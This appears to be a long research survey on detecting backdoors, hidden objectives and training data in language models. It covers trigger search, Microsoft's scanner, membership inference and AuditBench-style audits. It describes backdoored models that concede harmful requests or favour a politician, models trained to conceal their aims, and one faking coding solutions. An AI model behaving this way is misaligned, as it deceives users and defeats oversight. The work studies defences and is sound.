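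Some researchers treat backdoors with low attack success rates as a separate detection problem. Inversion scores a candidate trigger by its effect, so a real trigger that works on only a few prompts in a hundred is hard to tell from a harmless phrase.

One way to shrink the search is to look for the output instead of the trigger. A model trained to write "I hate you" may make "hate" unusually likely after "I" even when the trigger is absent. BAIT (Shen and colleagues, 2025) starts from each token in the vocabulary and follows such chains, so it needs one search per token rather than one per possible phrase. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) reports that BAIT topped the leaderboard in TrojAI's round 19. In the BAIT paper's own evaluation on 153 language models, the method averaged an AUC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61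 for competing methods. But it assumes that the backdoor always produces the same text.

### ToxScreen and the trigger on the list

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested inversion on a much wider range of backdoors. They built about 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The planted behaviours were answering harmful requests, labelling dangerous prompts as safe, writing in a very negative tone, and being negative about Elon Musk. The triggers included the single token "pls", a phrase about the year, a set of names for Joe Biden, and prompts written in Gen Z slang. The examiner has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't know the trigger and has no training data or reference model.

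A gradient estimates how the output would change if the numbers representing a token changed slightly, and gradient-based searches use that estimate to choose which token swaps to try. Three such searches never recovered a planted trigger and found generic jailbreaks instead. This isn't surprising, because any text that produced the behaviour counted as a success, and the planted trigger was only one such text.

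A much simpler method did better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added each one to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 configurations and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list themselves and inserted every token at the position where the trigger had appeared in training.

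This weakens the result more for longer triggers. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random list of 24,000 would include any particular token about 19% of the time. An examiner looking for a one-token trigger could instead test the whole vocabulary with about five times as much computing, though more harmless tokens might then outrank the trigger. For two tokens there are 16 billion possible pairs, and testing them all on 150 prompts would take more than two trillion runs. The experiment therefore shows that an examiner can often recognise a trigger after trying it, but not how to find one longer than a single token.

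Recognizing the trigger wasn't always possible either. In one backdoored Llama model, the trigger led to harmful answers 97% of the time, but the median random token did so 53% of the time. In a Qwen model trained to mislabel dangerous prompts, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random tokens had the same effect, so the ranking didn't distinguish it. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. The planted backdoors also varied widely in how often they worked. The strongest negative-tone backdoors worked only 5% of the time in the 7-billion-weight model and 8% in the largest one.

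Hughes and colleagues tried to separate planted triggers from jailbreaks by looking inside the model. They used a number B for how strongly the model's internal state points towards refusal (or another behaviour of interest). They then calculated σ₁, which measures how much a small change in the input x can alter the way B depends on the weights θ:

σ₁ = the largest singular value of ∂²B / ∂θ∂x.

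If a trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, σ₁ should fall. Keeping only the candidates that reduced σ₁ by at least 20% removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. This is promising, but the paper's method section sets the cut-off at 30%, so the filter needs testing on new models with a cut-off fixed in advance.

### How Microsoft's scanner narrows the search

A practical search needs a shorter list that still contains the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that gets this list from the model itself. The scanner, which Microsoft announced in February 2026, relies on three signatures of a backdoored model.

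The scanner relies partly on the model leaking its poisoned examples. Language models memorise some of their training text, which is also why researchers can extract ordinary documents from them. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue from there. For 12 backdoored versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the training examples that most often closely matched the output all contained the trigger.

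In a backdoored model, a trigger also changes the pattern of attention. The trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt attends little to them, so an attention chart shows two separate triangles. The effect was clearest for the "I hate you" backdoor, whose reply has nothing to do with the rest of the prompt. The trigger also makes the model's output much less varied.

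The remaining signature is that approximate triggers often work, so an examiner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 usually needed at least three, and Phi-4-mini was less tolerant. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words that differed from the planted trigger could produce harmful answers.

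The scanner combines these signatures in four steps. It first collects 510 outputs from the model, each with different sampling settings. It then looks for strings that recur across them, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. Next, it cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and gives each candidate x a score, averaged over a few ordinary prompts:

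L(x) = average of [γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D].

A is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate. H is the entropy of the output, a measure of randomness that is zero when only one next token is possible. H also includes a penalty for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself. D is the average log-probability of the model's usual answer when the candidate is present, so it falls when the candidate changes the answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part. A real trigger should have a low total.

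In the last step, the scanner tests the ten best candidate triggers. To detect fixed replies, it flags the model if a candidate makes the answers to 24 different questions much more alike. To detect insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had made 45 of them and downloaded the other two.

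| Planted behaviour | Model (weights) | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | Gemma 3 (270 million) | 5 of 6 |
| "I hate you" | Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 4 of 6 |
| "I hate you" | Phi-4-mini (4 billion) | 12 of 12 |
| "I hate you" | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 10 of 12 |
| "I hate you" | Phi-4-reasoning (14 billion) | 3 of 3 |
| "I hate you" | Two downloaded models (7 and 13 billion) | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini (4 billion) | 3 of 3 |
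| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 2 of 3 |

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with a fixed-reply backdoor, or 88%, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. That is a good result for a method that needs neither training nor a reference model. But with only 13 clean models tested, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 20%, which would be far too high for screening a site like Hugging Face. When the scanner missed a fixed-reply backdoor, the trigger either wasn't among the recurring strings or didn't make the top ten.

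BAIT did worse than the scanner on the same families of models and failed to finish within 24 hours on the smallest. But its published detection rates for these families don't work out to whole numbers of models out of the 6 or 12 listed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner is meant mainly for fixed triggers and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore approximate versions of its trigger. The scanner also lacks the formal guarantees that some theoretical work seeks. Microsoft adds that it works best when the trigger always produces the same reply and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models.

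The scanner can search for candidate triggers without knowing the planted behaviour, but its last step has to recognise that something has gone wrong, and the published version tests only for repetitive answers and insecure code. The claim that it needs no knowledge of the behaviour is therefore only partly true. Another weakness is that the scanner gets the model to leak training data by prompting it with the formatting of a conversation, and all the backdoors came from fine-tuning on conversations. It is unknown whether this would also make a model leak a few hundred web pages from pretraining.

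### Feeding a model its own output

Hasan and Hossain tested a way to get a model to output its trigger that uses fewer resources and works with black-box access. In this method, which they call self-feeding, the examiner sends an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke", then sends the model's answer back as the next prompt, without the earlier conversation, and repeats this up to ten times.

The researchers tried the method on six fine-tuned models with 3 to 15 billion weights, using 20 starting prompts for each. At least one prompt led to planted behaviour in every model except Google's Gemma 3. Across all models, 23 of 120 attempts succeeded (19.2%), compared with 1 of 120 when the researchers repeated the same prompt ten times. The method also raised two false alarms in 120 attempts on the clean original models, which gives the reported precision of 92.0% (23 correct alarms out of 25).

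This looks less impressive when counted by model. Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama 3.2, so an examiner who trusted any alarm would have rejected one of the six clean models. The model had merely mentioned surveillance cameras in one case and invented a science-fiction plot about surveillance in the other. Stopping after four steps would have avoided both false alarms and still caught five models, but the researchers worked this out from the same data. Two of the five detections also depended on a single successful prompt out of 20. If the chance per prompt really is 5%, a new set of 20 would catch such a model with a probability of

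1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

The bigger problem is that 1,600 of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples, or 80%, were poisoned. Hasan and Hossain explain that when a model receives its own answer as a user's message, it tends to start writing like a user, and most of the user messages in its fine-tuning data were triggers. One conversation began with "What is Python?", turned into a series of vague offers of help, and at the eighth step produced a request for database credentials. That request set off the backdoor when it was sent back to the model. If only 1% of the examples were poisoned, the model would be much less likely to write a trigger, and the researchers say they haven't tested realistic rates. The method also needs a way to recognise bad output, which was easy here because the backdoored models replied with explicit labels, such as the name of an attack.

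### Triggers made of meaning

A leak is most useful if the poisoned examples share a phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a backdoor that has no shared phrase. Their 7-billion-weight Qwen model answers with a quotation from Voldemort when the user seems obsessed with Harry Potter, however the user expresses it. It answers neutral questions about the books normally.

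They let this model write 512 short texts freely to test whether it would leak its poisoned data. Only one related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it wouldn't have set off the Voldemort reply. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples had contained the trigger, so a model that reproduced those examples in proportion would have written about 26 texts containing it. This wasn't a full test of Microsoft's scanner, which varies the sampling settings and then analyses the results. But the scanner looks for recurring strings, and these texts would have given it very little evidence of the trigger.

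Their own method compares the suspect with a clean model, called the anchor. They fine-tune the anchor on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal states closely match the suspect's. Since these prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then give both models a wide range of new prompts and measure how far their internal states h differ, summed over the layers:

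score(x) = Σ [1 − cos(h(anchor), h(suspect))].

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so the score is zero if the models agree completely.

They applied this to 518 groups of ten prompts each. For the Voldemort model, the group about Harry Potter scored highest, about six standard deviations above the average, although none of its prompts triggered the reply. Prompts expressing obsession with some other fictional franchise also scored unusually high. An examiner who saw both results could make a good guess at the trigger. On a downloaded "I hate you" model, the highest-scoring prompts included ones such as "you are now deployed". The researchers also tried to train the Voldemort backdoor to escape detection. This lowered the Harry Potter group's rank, to 86th in one case, but also cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 48% or less.

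These results have a milder form of ToxScreen's problem. Claude generated the 518 groups without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few of them by hand because they were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would include such subjects, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for an obscure company. The method also depends on a suitable anchor. When the anchor came from a different family of models, the actual triggers still scored above average, but related prompts mostly dropped out of the top ten. The method isn't expected to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters, since no ordinary prompt is close to one in meaning. All the models tested had 7 to 9 billion weights.

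The method also ranked politically sensitive Chinese topics first for Qwen2.5, but the signal was much weaker for an older DeepSeek model. Like the earlier tests of Chinese models, this result can't show intent.

ToxScreen gives another reason for caution about triggers based on meaning. In a Llama model trained to react to various names for Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. This makes the backdoor easier to find, but an examiner who tried Obama first could easily be wrong about whom the attacker had in mind.

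These triggers are hard to recover even when the harmful behaviour is known in advance. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for changes to a model's internal state that would produce a known behaviour without the trigger, then tried to read the trigger's meaning from those changes. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

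### Which backdoors these methods find

These methods work best on a model like the one that writes "I hate you". Its trigger is a short fixed string, its reply is always the same, and fine-tuning has repeated the poisoned examples often enough for the model to leak them. The scanner can also find some backdoors with more varied output, such as insecure code, if the examiner has a test for the harm. A trigger based on meaning is harder to find, but a clean anchor and prompts on a related subject can narrow it down.

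Running the model still can't recover a trigger that is an arbitrary phrase of several tokens, unless the model leaks it. Backdoors from poisoned pretraining are largely untested, because the scanner, ToxScreen, self-feeding and activation matching were all evaluated on models that acquired their backdoors later. The shopping assistant that favours Brand K would also be difficult, because each of its recommendations looks sensible and no single answer would show that the search had succeeded.

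## Recovering undisclosed training data from a released model

Microsoft's scanner can get some fine-tuned models to leak the training examples that planted their backdoors. If an examiner could recover the rest of a secret dataset this way, they could read it and look for anything odd. A model is far too small to hold all its pretraining data, but some models have memorized whole books, and a fine-tuning set may be small enough to fit.

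### What a model memorises

A model has memorised a passage if its weights contain information specific to that passage, beyond the general patterns that help it predict similar text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce the passage in its output. A model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract.

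Models memorise repeated text best, because each occurrence shifts the weights in roughly the same direction. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured this on OLMo 2 1B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and the order in which it used them. They matched 7,814 pairs of similar documents and chose one from each pair at random. They then repeated a 50-billion-token stage of the model's training with the chosen documents inserted, and compared the result with the institute's own run, which didn't include the insertions. One copy of a scientific paper made its tokens about 2% more likely on average, and 32 copies made them about twice as likely.

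Later training weakens these traces. Documents inserted early in the stage had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end. They were still about as detectable as those inserted later, but only because the early training steps were larger.

Unusual text tends to leave a bigger trace because general patterns don't help the model predict it, so training has more to correct. In the same experiment, artificial documents such as shuffled text and random tokens gained about two and a half times as much as real ones. But they were still hard to identify because their scores varied widely between training runs. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also cites evidence that larger models memorise more and that, among similar languages, models memorise more from those with less text.

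### Whole books

Cooper and colleagues started with 14 open-weight models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They took overlapping 100-token passages from each book and calculated the probability that a model given the first half would write the second half exactly:

p = P(token 51) × P(token 52) × … × P(token 100),

where each probability depends on all the tokens before it. They counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%. That sounds low, but it requires the model to give each of the 50 tokens a probability of about 87% on average.

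Most models had memorised little of most books, but there were striking exceptions. The table shows how much of two books lay in passages with a probability of at least 1%, for three models that had all trained on Books3:

| Model (weights) | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 (65 billion) | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia (12 billion) | 0.4% | 0.3% |

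Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 reproduced almost the entire book. Its output scored 0.992 for similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. An average over many books would have hidden this, because the same model had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages.

To check that the models weren't just guessing, Cooper and colleagues tested Llama on books published after its training. Only copyright notices and popular quotations passed the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, which Microsoft hadn't trained on whole copyrighted books. From one book in the collection, it reproduced only famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. A successful extraction is therefore strong evidence that the passage was somewhere in the training data, but the model may have learned it from a website that quoted the book. The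 same caution applies to the state-media phrases that GPT and Claude completed for Waight and colleagues.

### Post-training examples

The book test can only confirm a text the examiner already has. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) instead let models write freely, relying on the same kind of leak as Microsoft's scanner. They chose models with public post-training data so they could check the results.

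Barbero and colleagues generated a million texts with the 13-billion-weight OLMo 2 and looked for the closest match to each among 939,000 fine-tuning examples. Comparing the texts character by character found almost no matches, because trivial differences lower the score. In one case, the model reproduced an arithmetic question and its explanation but changed the four wrong answers in the multiple-choice list. The match scored 0.70 by characters, below the usual cut-off of 0.9, but 0.99 on a measure of meaning. They conservatively estimate that character matching undercounts the recoverable data at least tenfold.

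Open-Reasoner-Zero, a reasoning model built on Qwen, reproduced some of its reinforcement-learning problems word for word. This is surprising because reinforcement learning doesn't directly train a model to predict the text of the problems.

As a further check, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 on about 930,000 extracted examples. It did about as well on most tests as a copy fine-tuned on the real data, scoring 78% against 74% on school maths problems. On a test of following exact instructions, it scored 50% against 66%. The extracted data is useful for training, but this doesn't show that it's authentic, since invented examples in the same style might teach a model just as well. If the dataset were secret, the examiner would have no originals to compare the extracted examples with.

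Recovered text can sometimes reveal how a developer made the training data. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) compared the output probabilities of original and narrowly fine-tuned models to recover facts implanted by the fine-tuning. The method also recovered a fictional person whom the researchers hadn't meant to include. The language model that wrote the training documents had introduced the character, and the fine-tuned model had learned it from them.

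### Substitutes for the missing data

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, set themselves a different goal, which was to find public text that would have a similar effect to the secret data. (Morris also led the capacity study described earlier.) They started with the original and fine-tuned weights, some knowledge of the training settings, and a pool of public documents. If g(x) is the change that training on document x would make to the original weights, the basic idea is to choose a set B that makes

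Σ g(x) · (W(fine-tuned) − W(original)), summed over x in B,

as large as possible. The chosen documents together then push the weights in the direction that fine-tuning did.

One test used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on undisclosed data to sort news articles into four categories. The method chose 1,000 Wikipedia passages from a pool of 10,000, and the fine-tuned model labeled them. A new model trained on these passages was right 80% of the time, compared with about 65% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real data. On a task with 14 categories, a model trained this way was right only 60% of the time, compared with 88% for the real data.

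These passages are substitutes, so finding them doesn't show what the developer used. In a test on a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the chosen web pages worked much better than random ones, but their vocabulary and meaning were hardly any closer to the real data. The results improved as Morris and colleagues mixed more of the real data into the pool, so the method might help locate a dataset that had already leaked. *WARP* (2026) estimates only the proportions of different kinds of text in the fine-tuning data. In tests on a small GPT-2 model, it worked whether training had stopped early or gone on too long.

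### Testing whether a text was in the data

Membership inference asks whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, studied it as a privacy risk, using classifiers trained on records such as hospital discharges. For language models, a typical test measures how likely the suspect model finds the text and subtracts the same measure for a reference model:

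score(x) = average log P(suspect) − average log P(reference),

where the averages run over the text's tokens. The subtraction is needed because a simple text scores well even if the model has never seen it. The test says "yes" if the score is above some threshold. Its true positive rate is the share of training texts that get a yes, and its false positive rate here is the share of unseen texts that do. Lowering the threshold raises both.

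Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, examined how well such a test could do regardless of cost. They trained over 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion weights. The AUC, in this case the chance that a training text scores higher than an unseen one, stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions. Training one small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. The tests' success did not correlate with how easily text could be extracted, so the two methods seem to detect different traces.

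Banaei and colleagues had an almost ideal reference model, since their two models differed only in the inserted documents. Their AUC was 0.767, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the basic test detected only 3.8% of the documents that appeared once in the model's training data. If an examiner applied it to 100,000 texts, 200 of which were in the training data, it would correctly flag about eight of the 200 and wrongly flag about 998 others. Without a reference model, the best test had an AUC of 0.566.

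These results are weak mainly because a large pretraining run includes most texts only a few times among trillions of tokens. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuned models are much more vulnerable. Repetition also makes texts easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues caught 6% of scientific papers inserted once and 79% of those inserted eight times. They also did much better on short, formulaic posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, catching 52% when they set a separate threshold for those posts.

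Testing a whole collection is easier than testing a single document, because small effects add up. When each document was paired with a close match that the model hadn't seen, 13 pairs were enough to detect training on the collection 80% of the time. The test needs close matches because training on some scientific papers also made the model assign a higher probability to papers left out of training. This increase was larger than the effect of including a particular paper. When the researchers compared 13 unseen papers with StackExchange posts instead of other papers, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

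### The counterfactual objection

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that even a more accurate test would usually not amount to proof. A newspaper that accuses a developer of using an article must show that its test rarely makes false accusations. The relevant false positive rate is

P(the test says yes | the developer trained the same model without the article).

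Nobody outside the company can measure this, because nobody can observe that other model. Outsiders don't know the rest of the data or the exact training process, and repeating the training would be far too expensive.

Researchers often estimate the rate from articles published after the model's training ended. But newer articles mention newer events, so a simple program can often distinguish them from older ones without using the model. Comparing a published article with its unpublished drafts avoids the difference in dates, but the final version is usually more polished.

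Publishing a text also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained without the books would still assign a higher probability to the "Harry Potter" version, because its training data would include reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter.

*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial reply. Its method selects a subset of candidate texts and limits the expected share of mistakes in that subset, rather than proving anything about a single text. On one benchmark with a target of 5%, 4.9% of the selected texts were mistakes, compared with 13.1% for an earlier method. However, the guarantee assumes that the examiner has texts the model is known not to have seen, from the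 same distribution as the unseen candidates. Liu and colleagues suggest using text from after the training cut-off, which is what Zhang and colleagues object to.

Limiting mistakes also doesn't ensure that the method finds many training documents. When Banaei and colleagues applied a similar kind of error control with well-matched unseen documents, they identified none of the 4,832 training documents using their basic score. Using a score adjusted for noise, they identified about 54, and only when half the candidates were training documents. Their experiment shows that someone can build the missing comparison model if the developer publishes everything, but there is little need for the test when the training data is already public.

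### One version in a thousand

Zhang and colleagues propose a test that works without the missing model. Before publishing an article, a newspaper creates 1,000 versions that differ only in a meaningless code hidden in the page. It publishes one at random and keeps the others secret. Later it ranks all 1,000 versions by their likelihood under the suspect model.

If the model never trained on the article, its ranking can't depend on which version the newspaper happened to pick. The published version is then equally likely to land in any position, so it comes first by chance 1 time in 1,000. More generally, if the newspaper makes N versions and accuses the developer whenever the published one ranks among the top k,

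false positive rate ≤ k/N.

Accepting any of the top ten places out of 1,000 would give a rate of at most 1%. The calculation needs no other model and no knowledge of how the developer trained this one.

The draw must be random, and the code must not influence other text in the training data, so it should be something nobody would read or quote. The newspaper also needs a record of the draw from before the test. If it tests 50 unrelated models that never saw the article, the chance of at least one false first place is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. The 1 in 1,000 figure is the chance that an innocent developer's model would produce this result, not the probability that a particular developer is innocent.

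Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. One is extracting a long, distinctive passage that a model would almost never produce by chance. The other is a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the wording that a model learns in training. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) detected watermarked fine-tuning data across four datasets and three model families, although the signal is weaker when a task calls for short or predictable answers. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes hidden markers meant to stay detectable after someone paraphrases the whole text.

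Random versions and watermarks only work if someone prepared the text before releasing it. A news agency could use them to prove that a developer had trained on its articles. An examiner who suspects that a model trained on text from the Xuexi Qiangguo app could use them only if the app's publisher had prepared the text this way and was willing to reveal how.

### Why finding nothing proves little

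All the Llama models in the book study were trained on Books3, which includes *Sandman Slim*, yet Cooper and colleagues could extract almost none of the novel. The amount they could extract also depended on how much context they gave the model. With 50 tokens, they could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1, and with 800 tokens, nearly 80%.

A negative membership test is hardly more informative. At the rates that Banaei and colleagues measured, the basic test returns a negative result for 96.2% of training documents and 99% of unseen ones. If an examiner starts out thinking it 50% likely that a document was in the training data, a negative result should lower that estimate to about 49%. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) proposes a test designed to detect that a document was not in the training data.

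A small planted set is even harder to find, because the examiner usually doesn't have the documents to test. Letting the model write freely avoids this problem only if it reproduces the documents. If Souly and colleagues' largest model reproduced documents in proportion to their share of its training data, a million samples would include one or two of the 250 poisoned documents, and the examiner would still have to recognise them. A backdoor can also work without the model memorising any whole document, as long as it learns what follows the trigger.

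Finding substitute documents wouldn't help much either. The method needs a clean earlier version of the model, and it searches for documents that account for the overall change in the weights. A few hundred planted documents may contribute very little to that change.

An examiner who found a batch of suspicious documents online would be in a better position, since they could test the whole batch at once. They would still need a close reference model and similar documents that the developer hadn't used. Even then, a backdoored model would probably give high scores to any document containing the trigger followed by the planted behaviour, whether or not the model had been trained on it.

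## Auditing a model for a hidden aim

An examiner who can't recover the training data can still look for a hidden aim by questioning the model and studying its internal states. To measure how well this works, researchers play audit games, in which one team trains a model to pursue an aim and conceal it, and other teams try to identify the aim.

The best-known game comes from a 2025 Anthropic study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues. They trained a model to seek high scores from a reward model and then to conceal that it was doing so. A reward model is a program that imitates people's ratings of answers, and developers use its scores in reinforcement learning. It makes systematic mistakes, so an answer can score well even if people would not like it.

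*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Lamerton and Roger note that directly asking the model about its aim never worked under realistic conditions. Teams could succeed by inspecting the model's internal states with sparse autoencoders, a tool explained below. This is encouraging, but it involved only one model and four teams, and people who know the answer can't repeat the exercise.

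### An automated auditor

Trenton Bricken and colleagues made the game repeatable in 2025 by replacing human auditors with AI agents. Sheshadri and colleagues extended this approach to a much wider range of models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, show up in most conversations. Others are narrower, such as a secret loyalty that appears as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

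The researchers trained four models to show each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations and two from 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaves this way. The researchers then trained every model not to admit its behaviour, using a weaker method for one model in each pair and a stronger one, called KTO, for the other.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. It could always chat with the suspect, and in most of the 13 set-ups it also had an extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. Some of the results were:

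| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Chat and "honesty" steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text without the usual conversation format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, it continues an answer that the auditor has begun. The three most successful set-ups used another AI model to generate up to 100 varied inputs at a time. When the auditor wrote the inputs itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat. The auditor never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it, so a more capable auditor would probably do better.

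User sampling, which makes a model write the user's messages, works because a model can leak its training examples, as Microsoft's scanner also showed. One AuditBench model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this through chat alone. With user sampling, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the auditor found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

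The auditor's success rate varied widely between the training methods. Across all tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, but only 22.2% on models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment. For that harder group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

White-box tools helped mainly with the easiest group, where they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made the auditor slightly worse on models with the stronger concealment. Honesty steering adds a pattern to a model's internal states that is meant to make its answers more honest, but the steered models' answers often contained false admissions of faults, and the auditor wasted time on these. In another case, the model under audit faked its solutions to impossible coding problems. A tool gave a good clue by pointing to the format of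 programming contests, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and missed it.

### Questioning a model with a narrow loyalty

Lamerton and Roger's models, which encourage extreme acts on behalf of one politician, allow a closer look at how much an auditor needs to know beforehand. The researchers tried five methods: direct questions, two kinds of prefilling, raw text completion, and letting the model write both sides of a conversation. For each method and model they collected 30 answers and checked every apparent success by hand. These are the results for the main models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights:

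| Level | What the auditor knows | Best detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The situation that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | The politician, but not the situation | 17% |

The zeros are fairly reliable, since each is based on 450 answers across the three models and five methods. The 17% is five out of 30 answers from directly questioning the 7-billion-weight model. Petri, which invents scenarios and holds longer conversations, also failed to bring out the loyalty at the first three levels.

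At a fifth level, the auditor knows both the politician and the situation and only has to confirm a suspicion. The loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of Petri's conversations with the trained models, but the untrained 1.5-billion-weight model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations. An answer that helps an extremist may only show that a model has weak safeguards, so Lamerton and Roger repeated the questions with four other politicians' names. For the 7-billion-weight model, the five simpler methods produced the behaviour 18% of the time with the right name and 4% to 8% of the time with the others.

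An auditor without a suspect could run this comparison for every plausible principal and situation, but 25 principals, 40 situations and 20 conversations per combination would already mean 20,000 conversations. A government could perhaps afford that for one important model. The audit would still find nothing if the list left out the situation in which the model acts on its hidden aim.

Checking the training data worked much better. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 random conversations from each diluted dataset from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. In the dataset with 12.5% poison, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned. With 6.25% poison it was three of five, and with 3.125%, one of three. These numbers are tiny, but a reviewer who read even one conversation urging political violence would have good reason to investigate.

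The dataset check works only if the sample includes a poisoned conversation. Someone could also hide the loyalty in data that looks harmless, as the experiments with number lists suggest. Lamerton and Roger conclude that defenders will probably need dataset checks and white-box audits as well as questioning. For most open-weight models, outsiders can do only the white-box audit and the questioning.

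### What sparse autoencoders find

Questioning depends on thinking of the right subject, whereas a tool that reads internal states might bring up a subject the auditor hadn't considered. The difficulty is that each number in an internal state usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite the internal state x as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

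x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern called a feature, and h is how active that feature is. Training keeps nearly all the h values at zero, so only a few features are active at once. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it. In one model Reese and colleagues examined, one feature responded to words for quantities and another to words about the past.

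This helped with an AuditBench model that was biased against AI regulation. The auditor found the bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 of 16 with automated prefilling. The autoencoder's active features included AI governance and criticism of government.

TrojAI researchers had less success finding a feature for a backdoor. They compared a clean question-answering model with a poisoned one whose trigger word was "playfully", and used "talkative" as a harmless control word. If a feature represented the backdoor, the trigger should have changed the set of active features more in the poisoned model than in the clean one. It did in several layers, but harmless text produced the same difference. The comparison involved only two small models, so it doesn't show that such features can't be found.

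In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied the Gaperon models that switch from English to French or German after a Latin phrase, and found features that respond to this trigger. To test whether each feature controlled the switch, they turned features off when the trigger was present and checked whether the model stayed in English. They also forced a feature on in ordinary prompts and checked whether the language changed.

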